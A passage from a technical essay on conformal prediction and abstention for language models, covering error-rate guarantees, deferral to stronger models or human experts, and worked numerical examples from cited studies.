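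The formula is exact only if the sets miss the right answer at exactly the rate α. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove this for a version of conformal prediction in which each right answer joins the calibration sample before the next question arrives and ties are broken at random. With a fixed calibration sample, the miss rate varies around α. For 200 calibration questions, its standard deviation is about 2 percentage points, so the 16% would have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. With three or more options, the formula gives only an upper limit.

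### Three guarantees that are easy to confuse

A user of a model that can defer might want any of three guarantees:

| Guarantee | Rate that stays at or below the chosen level | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of all questions whose set misses the right answer | Split conformal prediction |
| Joint error rate | Share of all questions that the model answers wrongly | Conformal risk control |
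| Selective error rate | Share of the model's own answers that are wrong | Confidence limits on the answers it gives |

Suppose a model answers 200 of 1,000 questions, defers the other 800, and gets 100 of its answers wrong. Its joint error rate is 10%, because it answered 100 of the 1,000 questions wrongly. Its selective error rate is 50%. The two are connected by the answer rate:

$$\text{selective error rate} = \frac{\text{joint error rate}}{\text{answer rate}}$$

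Under the singleton rule, a coverage guarantee also limits the joint error rate (how often the model answers and is wrong), because every wrong singleton is a set that misses the correct answer. This limit is looser than necessary, since larger sets that miss the correct answer also count toward the allowed miss rate, even though the model defers on them.

The joint error rate matters to an operator who has to correct every mistake the system makes. Someone who has just received an answer needs the selective error rate, because they already know the model didn't defer.

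### Limiting the joint error rate

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, limit the joint error rate without building sets. The model answers when its confidence is at or above a cut-off λ, and abstains otherwise. They set the cut-off by conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from missed answers to other kinds of loss. Let $W(\lambda)$ be the number of calibration questions that the model answers wrongly at cut-off λ. The method picks the lowest cut-off for which

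$$\frac{W(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the model may answer at most nine of them wrongly. The calculation adds one error to that count in case the model also gets the new question wrong, which gives (9 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.1.

The proof resembles the one for coverage. It starts from the lowest cut-off at which the model would answer at most a share α of all $n+1$ questions wrongly, including the new one. The questions are exchangeable, so the new one is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, and the chance that the model answers it wrongly at this cut-off is at most α. The calibrated cut-off is at least as high, because it is computed as if the model answered the new question wrongly. Raising the cut-off can only remove wrong answers, so the chance of a wrong answer is still at most α.

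Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method on open-ended questions with Google's Gemini Pro, using agreement among sampled answers as the measure of confidence. The joint error rate stayed within the target. On a data set with long answers, the model abstained much less often with this measure than with token probabilities, while on one with short answers the two measures did about equally well.

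A model with a low joint error rate can be useful or nearly useless. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions, and each has a cut-off that lets through a quarter of its wrong answers. Both have a joint error rate of 5%. If the first model's cut-off also lets through only a quarter of its right answers, it answers 25% of questions and gets 20% of those wrong, the same as if it had deferred at random. If the second model's cut-off lets through 90% of its right answers, it answers 77% of questions and gets 6.5% of those wrong.

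Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, prove that abstention raises accuracy only when right answers pass the cut-off more often than wrong ones. They sampled several chains of reasoning per question, weighted each chain's vote by a quality score, and used the winning answer's share of the vote as its confidence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an ordinary majority vote was right 82.3% of the time and the weighted vote 87.4%. With a cut-off set for a joint error rate of 10%, the model abstained on fewer than 5% of problems and was right on 90.1% of the rest. Weighting the votes therefore added 5.1 percentage points, and abstention added 2.7.

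### Limiting the selective error rate

*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) notes that conformal risk control can't limit the selective error rate directly, because a higher cut-off can raise that rate. If a model gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a higher cut-off removes 20 right answers and no wrong ones, the rate rises from 10% to 12.5%.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use confidence limits instead. For each possible cut-off, they count the calibration questions the model would answer and the wrong answers among them. If the questions are independent draws, the number of wrong answers follows a binomial distribution, so the standard Clopper–Pearson formula gives an upper limit on the true selective error rate that holds for, say, 95% of calibration samples. They choose the cut-off with the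 highest answer rate among those whose limit is at or below the target. If the model answers 200 calibration questions and the target is 10%, at most 12 of the answers (6%) may be wrong.

They tested the method on CommonsenseQA and measured uncertainty by how much ten sampled answers disagreed. The table shows averages over 100 random splits into calibration and test questions, with a target of 10%.

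| Model | Error rate when it answers everything | Answer rate | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.8% | 86.5% | 9.2% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 18.2% | 83.9% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 60.8% | 9.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 34.7% | 13.2% | 7.1% |

For Vicuna 7B, which was wrong on 41% of questions, the method found no acceptable cut-off in 66 of the 100 splits. At a stricter target of 5%, Qwen2.5 14B still answered 66.1% of questions, and 4.4% of its answers were wrong.

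The proof doesn't quite cover these experiments. A user who tries many cut-offs may find one that passes by luck, so the proof divides the allowed chance of failure among all of them. Dong and Shinnou instead gave each cut-off the full chance. They justify this by fixed-sequence testing, in which one tests the cut-offs in a set order and stops at the first that doesn't pass, but their published algorithm continues past it. Every model's average selective error rate was still below the target when that target was 10%.

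In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fix the answer rate instead. They rank the calibration questions by the model's uncertainty and set the cut-off so that the model will answer, say, 60% of new questions. They then calculate a lower limit on the accuracy of those answers from the share of right calibration answers that pass the cut-off. The calculation treats the model's accuracy on the calibration questions as its true accuracy, so the limit is only approximate for small samples. Across six data sets, an average of 75.0% of the answers were right, which was better than the methods they compared it with.

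### How often a model has to defer

A model that makes many mistakes can't reach a low selective error rate without deferring often, whatever the method. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum. Let $e$ be the model's error rate when it answers everything, $r$ the target for the selective error rate, and $a$ the answer rate. Wrong answers on at most a share $ra$ of all questions may get through. The rest must be among the deferred questions, whose share is $1-a$. So $e \le ra + (1-a)$, which gives

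$$1 - a \ge \frac{e - r}{1 - r}$$

Five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters were wrong, on average, on 51.6% of MMLU questions in science and technical subjects and 33.3% in the humanities. To limit errors to 10% of the questions they answer, they would have to defer on at least 46.2% of the science and technical questions and 25.9% of the humanities questions.

A model reaches this minimum only if it never defers a question it would have got right. In Dong and Shinnou's test, Qwen2.5 14B had a minimum of 7.6% and deferred 13.5% of questions, while Vicuna 13B had a minimum of 27% and deferred 87%. Most of Vicuna's deferrals therefore occurred because its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly and because the confidence limit included a safety margin.

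Kotte also tried three kinds of confidence limit on 716 combinations of model, data set, confidence measure and target, with targets of at most 20%. The three limits certified 51, 72 and 80 combinations respectively. Only eight of those 80 were among the 628 combinations in which the loss varied substantially from item to item. Small samples were part of the reason so few were certified. The two MMLU sets had 400 questions each, 240 of them for calibration.

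Even a perfect record proves little if it is short. If the true selective error rate is $r$, the chance that $m$ answers in a row are all right is $(1-r)^m$. To rule out this kind of luck for $G$ candidate cut-offs with a total failure chance of δ, a user needs

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(G/\delta)}{-\ln(1-r)}$$

In Balaji's example, 20 cut-offs, a failure chance of 10% and a target of 10% require 51 calibration answers without a mistake. A 5% target requires 104, and a 1% target would require 528. People will want to hold strong models to a 1% target, so certifying them takes more labelled questions.

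The guarantee is less useful when the method seldom finds an acceptable cut-off, because every calibration sample without one counts as a success (a model that never answers can't be wrong). If the method fails on at most a share $\delta$ of samples and finds a cut-off in a share $P$ of them, the chance that a cut-off it finds lets through too many errors can be as high as $\delta / P$. In one of Balaji's simulations, the method found a cut-off in only 0.4% of calibration samples, and 69% of those cut-offs let through too many errors. The excess was usually small, however, with a median of 4% to 12% of the target in most settings.

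Dong and Shinnou's results may include a real case of this problem. With a 5% target, the method found a cut-off for Vicuna 13B in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average selective error rate in those splits was 5.5%. A user can check for it by repeating the procedure on random parts of the calibration sample and counting how often it finds a cut-off.

These guarantees also depend on the new questions resembling the calibration questions. When Kotte calibrated on one data set and tested on another, the selective error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Balaji found that the rate exceeded the target in 40 of 45 cases when the new task was harder than the calibration task, and in none of the 27 cases when the new task was easier.

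### Empty sets and the error level for a strong model

The singleton rule can make a model defer on questions it would get right when the model is more accurate than the coverage target. Suppose a model is right on 95% of questions and α is 0.1. Without ties, the sets miss about 10% of the right answers, but the model's first choice is wrong on only 5% of questions. Every nonempty LAC set contains the first choice, so on at least about 5% of questions, the first choice is right and the set is empty.

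The tables below show how this affects deferral. The first describes an invented model that is right on 950 of 1,000 four-option questions.

| Questions | Probabilities of the four options | Times each option is right |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 97%, 1.5%, 1%, 0.5% | 792, 5, 2, 1 |
| 150 | 80%, 15%, 3%, 2% | 129, 16, 3, 2 |
| 50 | 55%, 30%, 10%, 5% | 29, 14, 5, 2 |

The second shows the LAC sets for a large calibration sample with the same mix of questions.

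| Error level | Lowest probability kept | Empty sets | Singletons | Larger sets | Wrong singletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 97% | 200 | 800 | 0 | 8 (1.0%) |
| 0.10 | 80% | 50 | 950 | 0 | 29 (3.1%) |
| 0.06 | 55% | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 50 (5.0%) |
| 0.03 | 15% | 0 | 800 | 200 | 8 (1.0%) |
| 0.005 | 1.5% | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | – |

Raising the error level from 0.06 to 0.10 makes the model defer more often, even though the user is accepting more errors. The model answers the same 800 questions at 0.25 as at 0.03, but the other 200 sets are empty at 0.25 and contain two options each at 0.03. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues also found that two error levels can give the same answer rate. In one of their tests, on a chemical data set, the share of sets with a single option stayed below about 40% at every error level.

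Deferral on an empty set is called novelty rejection, because no option resembles the earlier examples, and deferral on a set with more than one option is called ambiguity rejection. The distinction makes more sense for scores that measure how unusual a question is than for LAC with token probabilities, which must add up to 100% even when the question is nonsense. With LAC, an empty set means only that no option reached the cut-off.

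If a user accepts 10% wrong answers and the model gets only 5% wrong, the model doesn't need to defer. It can answer every question, including those with empty sets, as Ye and colleagues had their models do. If 5% is too many, α should be below the model's own error rate, and the user can estimate how far below from the bound on singleton errors. For example, if the user wants at most 2% of answers to be wrong and expects the model to answer 80% of questions, α should be 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016. The user then needs at least 62 calibration questions to avoid an infinite threshold, and several hundred would make the result much steadier.

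A user may instead try several error levels and keep the one with the fewest wrong singletons on the calibration questions. The chosen level will tend to look better than it is, so the user needs a confidence limit like Dong and Shinnou's.

### Set size against a plain cut-off

The obvious alternative to the singleton rule is to answer whenever the most probable option is above some cut-off. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues trace the theory of such rules to papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970. If a wrong answer costs 1, a deferral costs $d$, and the top option has a true probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected cost of $1-p$. The model should therefore answer when

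$$p \ge 1 - d$$

This is known as Chow's rule. With $d = 0.1$, it gives the first section's 90% threshold for acting without a check. If the model's probabilities are correct, no other rule has a lower expected loss. An overconfident model needs a threshold chosen using questions with known answers, as in Plaut and colleagues' test.

With two options, the singleton rule with LAC is equivalent to a cut-off on the top option's probability. If sets include every option with at least 20%, a set is a singleton exactly when the top option has more than 80%. With four options, the singleton rule differs from a cut-off because it also depends on how the remaining probability is split. If sets include every option with at least 8%, a question with probabilities of 80%, 7%, 7% and 6% gets a singleton, so the model answers it. A question with 85%, 10%, 3% and 2% gets a set of two options, so the model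 defers. If the probabilities are correct, the model answers a question it has a 20% chance of getting wrong and defers on one where that chance is 15%.

Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, looked for the sets that least often contain more than one option while meeting the coverage target. In their solution, the set contains only the top option if its probability is above a cut-off, and all the options otherwise. A set with all the options always contains the correct one, so misses occur only in single-option sets. The joint error rate therefore equals the miss rate, which the coverage target limits.

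They also propose a compromise, SOCOP, which balances the number of singletons against the average set size. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU at 95% coverage.

| Score | Sets with more than one option | Options per set |
|---|---|---|
| LAC | 67.5% | 2.43 |
| SOCOP | 58.7% | 2.48 |
| Plain cut-off | 54.4% | 2.63 |

The plain cut-off lets the model answer about 46% of questions, compared with 33% for LAC. All of the cut-off's misses are wrong answers, so about 11% of its answers are wrong (5% out of 46%). LAC's selective error rate could be as high as 15%, but it may well be below 11% because some of its misses are in larger sets. These figures alone don't show which score is better for deciding when to answer.

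Comparing the accuracy of models that can defer is fair only if they answer the same share of questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

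One study compared a plain confidence cut-off with three methods that train a model to abstain, using open factual questions. For the cut-off, the model was first trained only to answer accurately, and a small network then estimated its confidence from its internal states. At the same answer rates, the cut-off's average selective error rate was 1.5 to 9.4 points lower. An operator can also change a cut-off at any time, whereas each model trained to abstain had a roughly fixed answer rate.

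These rules can limit the harm from overconfidence only to the extent that the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For example, the earlier hypothetical model that gave every chosen answer about 98% would defer every question under the singleton rule, because its sets contain all four options at α = 0.1. With a plain cut-off, it would answer either every question or none.

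A prediction set is useful for deferral when whoever receives the question chooses from the set, as in KnowNo. Coverage is then the guarantee the user needs, because it limits how often the set omits the right option. If the recipient starts from scratch, the set adds nothing beyond what a well-chosen cut-off provides.

In *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe a system that gives a single answer when confidence is high, shows a prediction set when it is moderate, and abstains when it is low. The system has two thresholds, each with its own error level, which they tuned by reinforcement learning on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

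The reported coverage is above 90%, but this is not a conformal guarantee, because the error levels were chosen by their results on the test questions and some abstentions were counted as covered. The threshold for a single answer also no longer has its usual meaning, because it applies only to the top option. With the earlier threshold of 0.92, the system would give a single answer to every four-option question, since the top option always has a probability of at least 25%. To keep the guarantee, one would have to fix both error levels in advance or tune them on separate questions, and calculate coverage from the sets alone.

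## What happens to a deferred question: second attempts, stronger models and people

Deferring a question helps only if the recipient does better on it than the model would have, and by enough to justify the cost. Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$ and a review costs $c$. Let $e_M$ be the share of the deferred questions that the model would have got wrong, and $e_R$ the share that the recipient gets wrong. Deferral then pays when

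$$c + e_R L < e_M L, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad e_M - e_R > \frac{c}{L}$$

Both error rates are for the deferred questions only. These are usually harder than the rest, so a reviewer's record on all questions can be misleading.

The invented model from the previous section is right on 950 of 1,000 questions. At an error level of 0.03, it answers 800 and defers 200. Its first choice would have been wrong on 42 of the deferred questions (21%). Suppose a mistake costs as much as ten reviews, and a human reviewer gets 5% of the deferred questions wrong. Letting the model answer those 200 questions would then cost as much as 420 reviews. Deferring them would cost 200 for the reviews and 100 for the reviewer's ten mistakes. The total of 300 is 120 less than letting the model answer. If the reviewer got 15% wrong, deferring would cost 500, which is more than letting the model answer.

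Even with the better reviewer, most of these deferrals aren't worth making. On 150 of the 200 questions, the model is wrong only 14% of the time, so a reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time improves on it by 9 points, short of the 10 required. Deferring those 150 loses 15. On the other 50, the model is wrong 42% of the time, and deferring them saves 135. Setting the error level to 0.04 would defer only those 50.

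Some mistakes also do more harm than others. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) studied yes-or-no decisions, such as detecting fraud or predicting truck failures, on 15 data sets without language models. It treated missing a positive case as ten times as bad as a false alarm. With a single threshold and a 90% coverage target, the prediction sets contained the right answer for only 30.5% of positive cases on average, because these cases were too rare to affect overall coverage much. Separate thresholds for positive and negative cases raised this to 92.2%, but the system then deferred 38% of all cases.

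Singh and colleagues report that deferral cut total costs by 39% at a review cost of 0.5, compared with a tuned cut-off that never defers. The size of this saving is doubtful. The comparison puts the cost of the tuned cut-off at 0.510 per case, while the paper's main table puts it at 0.340, and the review cost can't explain the difference because the tuned cut-off sends no cases to a reviewer. In the main table, the version that saved the most on mistakes reduced their cost to 0.021 by deferring 71.9% of cases. If the reviewer is always right, the break-even review cost is the reduction in the cost of mistakes divided by the share of cases deferred. For this version it would be only 0.44, which is below the review cost of 0.5 used in the comparison.

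### Asking the same model again

A deferred question can go back to the same model, which costs less than asking a stronger model or a person. Vishwakarma and colleagues propose conformal revision of questions (CROQ), which removes the options outside the prediction set, relabels the rest from A onwards and asks the model again. The first answer stands if the set contains none, one or all of the options.

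Let $r_k$ be the share of questions whose sets contain $k$ options, $\rho_k$ the share of those sets that include the right answer, and $f(k)$ the model's accuracy on the revised questions that still include it. If the original accuracy was $a$ and no sets are empty, CROQ changes it by

$$\Delta = \sum_{k=1}^{m} r_k\,\rho_k\,f(k) - a$$

The formula shows that a second attempt needs small sets that usually contain the right answer and a model that chooses better from a short list. The last condition can fail. The table shows the results for Microsoft's Phi-3 mini on four-option MMLU questions, with a 95% coverage target and LAC scores.

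| Options in the set | Share of questions | Sets with the right answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.3% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 22.9% | 91.5% | 70.3% | 66.9% |
| 3 | 21.2% | 93.2% | 52.7% | 50.7% |
| 4 | 18.6% | 100% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| All | 100% | 94.7% | 70.3% | 69.1% |

In this case, Phi-3 must have abandoned right answers when it saw the shorter list, perhaps because the letters had changed. Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest that accuracy may sometimes drop because CROQ removes the right answer, but that can't explain this drop. A nonempty LAC set always contains the model's first choice, so if CROQ removed the right answer, the model had already chosen a wrong one. Removing right answers still capped the second attempt's accuracy on the two-option sets at 91.5%.

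The method works better on longer lists. The next table gives the average change in accuracy for three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, first with LAC and then with the learned score CP-OPT.

| Question set | Options | Change with LAC | Change with CP-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | −0.4 points | 0.0 points |
| MMLU | 10 | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| MMLU | 15 | +2.2 | +2.7 |
| Choosing a software tool | 4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
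| Choosing a software tool | 10 | +2.9 | +3.2 |
| Choosing a software tool | 15 | +3.4 | +4.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 4 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 10 | 0.0 | +2.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 15 | +0.2 | +2.2 |

LAC significantly improved 9 of the 27 individual results, and CP-OPT improved 13. The largest gain was 7.2 points, for Llama 3 8B choosing among 15 tools. Accuracy first rises and then falls as the error level increases, because a very low level removes hardly any options and a high one removes too many right answers. A user would have to find the best level on separate questions.

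A second attempt can't correct a confident mistake. About 5% of Phi-3's one-option sets were wrong, and CROQ never asks those questions again.

Shortening the list can also save money when the second model is expensive. In one test, GPT-4 wrote database queries and needed descriptions of the relevant tables in its prompt. A separate score, calibrated by conformal prediction, reduced the average number of tables described from 7.3 to 2.7. This cut the cost by 45% and left accuracy on 200 queries almost unchanged (32.5% against 32.0%).

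### Passing the question to a reasoning model

A stronger model is usually more expensive, so deferral here is meant to use it only when necessary. *CP-Router* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) built prediction sets from an ordinary chat model's token probabilities, applied the singleton rule, and sent the deferred questions to a reasoning model.

The user doesn't choose the error level. CP-Router tries many levels and keeps the one that maximises

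$$\beta H_{\text{full}} + H_{\text{binary}}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is highest when cases are spread evenly. $H_{\text{full}}$ measures how evenly the sets are spread over the possible sizes, and $H_{\text{binary}}$ measures how evenly they are split between singletons and all other sets. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

This criterion ignores the price of the reasoning model and how much better it is than the chat model. Its second term is highest when half the sets contain a single answer, even if the chat model could safely answer nine questions in ten. Su and colleagues also computed the criterion on the test questions. That doesn't require the right answers, but it makes the error level depend on the test questions, whereas the coverage guarantee requires the level to be fixed in advance.

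The table shows results for Qwen2.5 14B and a reasoning model of the same size. "Tokens saved" is the reduction in output tokens compared with sending every question to the reasoning model.

| Question set | Chat model | Reasoning model | CP-Router | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 46.9% | 93.4% | 92.4% | 22.8% |
| High school mathematics | 31.5% | 84.3% | 84.7% | 7.3% |
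| College mathematics | 36.2% | 83.8% | 82.5% | 7.5% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 44.9% | 59.9% | 59.5% | 21.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 25.2% | 44.0% | 44.7% | 7.9% |
| STEM-MCQA (science and engineering) | 30.4% | 79.0% | 77.3% | 7.5% |

On average, CP-Router saved 12% of the tokens and lost 0.6 points of accuracy. Giving a random fifth of the questions to the chat model saved 19% but lost 6.7 points, so singletons were a useful sign that the chat model could handle a question. There were few such questions because the chat model was weak on these tests. With a pair of 8-billion-parameter models, CP-Router saved an average of 9%.

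A plain cut-off did nearly as well. When the chat model kept every question on which it gave its top option a probability of at least about 60%, average accuracy was the same 73.5% and the saving was 10%. CP-Router's small advantage may come from adjusting to each question set, whereas the cut-off was the same for all six. A cut-off tuned on each set would be a fairer comparison.

Prediction sets built from one model also can't show whether another model is better. On Chinese chemistry questions, the chat model was right 82% of the time and the reasoning model 72%. The prediction sets for these questions averaged only 1.17 options at an error level of 0.2, so few questions would have been transferred. But every transfer to another model has to meet the same condition as a transfer to a person, and checking it requires questions that both models have answered.

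### People who see the set

When a deferred question goes to a person, the prediction set can serve as advice. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a preregistered randomised experiment with 450 paid participants. There were three tasks: recognising one of 20 objects in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing which of ten emotions an online comment expressed, and deciding which of ten kinds of name a sentence contained.

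For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most probable options, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list and told participants what it was. Participants who saw a list could choose an option outside it. The table gives effect sizes, which are differences in average accuracy divided by the typical spread between participants. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

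| Task | Accuracy of the model alone | Options per conformal set | Effect against no help | Effect against three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six effects were statistically significant. Conformal sets therefore helped people more than lists of a fixed length, though the experiment can't show whether they helped more because they were shorter on average or because their length signalled the model's uncertainty. Conformal sets made people clearly faster only on the names task.

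On the emotions and names tasks, however, the model alone was more accurate than people who saw its sets. In the emotions task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three options, while the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time. Passing all the questions in these two tasks to people would therefore have lowered accuracy. One reason may be that the models for these tasks had been trained on examples from the same data sets, while the object model had not.

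The experiment is also weaker evidence for deferral than for advice in general. Participants answered every question, and the model's sets helped most when they contained a single option. Under the singleton rule, the model would have answered those questions itself. People who worked without help did worse on questions where the model's sets were larger. Deferral would therefore send people the questions they find hardest and on which the sets help them least.

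Straitouri and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, let experts choose only from the set. They search for the error level at which the expert is most accurate, since a large set hardly helps and a small one too often lacks the right answer. Cresswell and colleagues note that this study used simulated experts. In a follow-up with real people, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared sets that participants had to choose from with sets they could overrule. Hullman and colleagues report that people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from the set.

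Whether the restriction helps depends on when people would otherwise choose an answer outside the set. Suppose the sets contain the right answer on 900 of 1,000 questions. Without the restriction, people choose an outside answer on 60 of those 900 and are always wrong. If the restriction leads them to the right answer on 40 of the 60, they gain 40 right answers. On the other 100 questions, the restriction makes every answer wrong. People who would have got 20 of those right lose 20, for a net gain of 20. An expert who would have got 50 of them right loses 50, for a net loss of 10. The restriction therefore suits people who tend to overrule the model for bad reasons, but it can harm the experts one would most want to defer to.

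### What an expert can do with a set

Hullman and colleagues doubt that prediction sets are a good form of advice. With a calibrated probability for every option, a decision maker who has no other information can work out which action has the lowest average loss. A prediction set doesn't allow this because it doesn't rank its members. In an example adapted from theirs, a doctor thinks a skin mark has a 50% chance of being eczema, 33% of being psoriasis and 17% of being melanoma. The doctor then sees a prediction set with 95% coverage that contains only psoriasis and melanoma. The doctor could revise the probabilities in two ways, neither of which the coverage guarantee supports. Keeping the old proportions within the set gives 63% for psoriasis, 32% for melanoma and 5% for eczema. Treating the members of the set as equally likely gives 50% for each.

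The emotions task suggests that people answer less accurately when the options in a set aren't ranked. The researchers withheld the model's ranking from participants. Those given conformal sets chose an option from the set 92% of the time but were right only 59% of the time, so about a third of all their answers were wrong options from inside the set. Someone who always took the model's first choice would have been right 67% of the time.

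Both doctors could also be wrong about the 95%, which is an average over all sets. In Vishwakarma and colleagues' results, when Gemma 2 answered MMLU questions with 15 options, its LAC sets had 94.6% coverage overall. The sets with all 15 options, which made up 42% of the total, always contained the right answer, but those with two options contained it only 69% of the time. A person who received a two-option set and trusted the overall figure would think there was about a 5% chance that both options were wrong, when the actual rate was 31%.

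The last part of the objection is that the guarantee is hard to apply when the expert has information the model lacks, which is exactly when deferral makes sense. Suppose the model judges the skin mark from a photograph, while the doctor has also learned that the mark appeared last week. Even a perfectly calibrated probability is then right only on average over patients with similar photographs, and the doctor may do worse by following it. If the expert has no extra information, Hullman and colleagues argue, a statistical model will usually make better use of what they share, so the best choice would be to let the model decide.

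The second half of that argument is too strong for language models. CP-Router's reasoning model saw the same text as the chat model but got 93% of the elementary mathematics questions right, compared with the chat model's 47%. A recipient can therefore improve on a model by thinking longer. Sets can also save effort when there are too many options to consider one by one, as Hullman and colleagues acknowledge. This benefit is substantial with about a thousand possible labels but small with four options.

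Kiyani and colleagues (2025) proved a result in favour of sets, which Hullman and colleagues describe. It concerns a cautious decision maker who knows only the set and its coverage, and who wants the lowest possible limit on the loss, allowing the loss to exceed it with a probability of at most α. If α is at most a half, the best strategy is to look at the worst loss each action could cause if one of the options in the set is right, and take the action for which this is smallest:

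$$a^*(C) = \arg\min_{a}\ \max_{y \in C} L(a, y)$$

Suppose treating the mark as psoriasis leads to a loss of 0 if the doctor is right and 100 if it is melanoma, while referring the patient to a specialist leads to a loss of 5 either way. The worst loss is 100 for treatment and 5 for referral, so the cautious doctor refers the patient. The doctor would do the same if melanoma had a probability of only 1%, although the average loss from treatment would then be 1, compared with 5 for referral. The result justifies sets for people who want protection against bad outcomes, but not for those who want the lowest average loss.

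Applied to multiple-choice questions, the strategy leads to the singleton rule. Suppose a mistake has a loss of 1 and a deferral has a loss of less than 1. If the set contains only one option, choosing it has a worst-case loss of 0. If the set contains two or more, any answer could be wrong, so the worst-case loss is 1 and the cautious choice is to defer. Someone minimising average loss would instead use Chow's cut-off on the probability. The strategy doesn't help the person who has to answer the deferred question, because every option then has the same worst-case loss.

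*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a different design, in which an expert first lists the plausible options. The system then removes unlikely options from this list and adds likely ones that the expert left out, using one threshold for removing and another for adding. It sets the first threshold on calibration questions where the expert's list contained the right answer, and the second on those where it didn't. This guarantees that the system removes the right answer with a probability of at most ε when the expert listed it, and adds it with a probability of at least 1 − δ when the expert didn't.

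Suppose the person's lists contain the right answer 85% of the time, ε is 5% and δ is 30%. The final sets will contain it at least 0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 70% = 91.25% of the time. This method addresses the objection about private knowledge better than a set from the model alone, because the first guarantee covers the right answers already on the person's lists, whatever the reason they were included. It also takes more work, since the person has to make a list for every new question and every calibration question. People may also change how they write their lists after seeing what the system does with them, which would break exchangeability.

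For that situation, the researchers adjust the thresholds after each question, once the right answer is known. Their paper *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends this to conversations of several rounds and includes a test with online workers solving picture puzzles. Tightening or loosening the two limits changed people's accuracy in predictable ways.

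### Choosing among several experts

An organisation may have several people who could take a deferred question. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses the options in the prediction set to choose between them. It measures each expert's accuracy on past cases where both the right answer and the expert's answer were among those options, then sends the question to the expert with the highest accuracy. If the set contains psoriasis and melanoma, the best choice might be someone who is mediocre overall but very good at telling those two apart.

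The researchers tested the method on photographs of ten kinds of object, labelled by real people, and on images of seven types of skin lesion, labelled by nine simulated experts whose accuracy ranged from 14% to 80%. They compared it with a network trained to decide who should answer. The table shows results for one image classifier, ResNet-18.

| Method | Objects: accuracy | Objects: deferred | Skin lesions: accuracy | Skin lesions: deferred |
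|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 91.7% | 0% | 81.2% | 0% |
| Best single expert | 99.0% | 100% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Choice based on the set | 99.2% | 49% | 89.6% | 39% |
| Trained deferral | 99.6% | 100% | 89.2% | 15% |

On skin lesions, the combination was about eight points more accurate than either the model or the best expert alone, so the gain came from sending the right questions to the right recipient. The set-based method needed 840 labelled cases per expert instead of 8,000, and adding a new expert requires no retraining. But it deferred 39% of cases, while the trained system reached almost the same accuracy by deferring 15%. The 24 extra reviews per 100 cases avoid less than half a mistake, so they are worthwhile only if a mistake is at least as bad as about 55 extra reviews. Part of the difference is due to the trained system's more accurate classifier.

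The score can be misleading when experts may answer freely, because it ignores past cases in which an expert chose something outside the set. An expert might have named psoriasis or melanoma on 40 of 100 relevant cases, always correctly, and been wrong on the other 60. That expert would score 100%, while one who was right on 90 of the 100 could score lower. This matters less if experts have to choose from the set.

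The method also depends on categories that mean the same thing in every case, as psoriasis does in every photograph. But option B is a different answer in every multiple-choice question, so an expert's record of confusing B with C doesn't measure their knowledge. For such questions, an organisation would have to compare experts by subject instead, and would need enough past answers from each expert in each subject.
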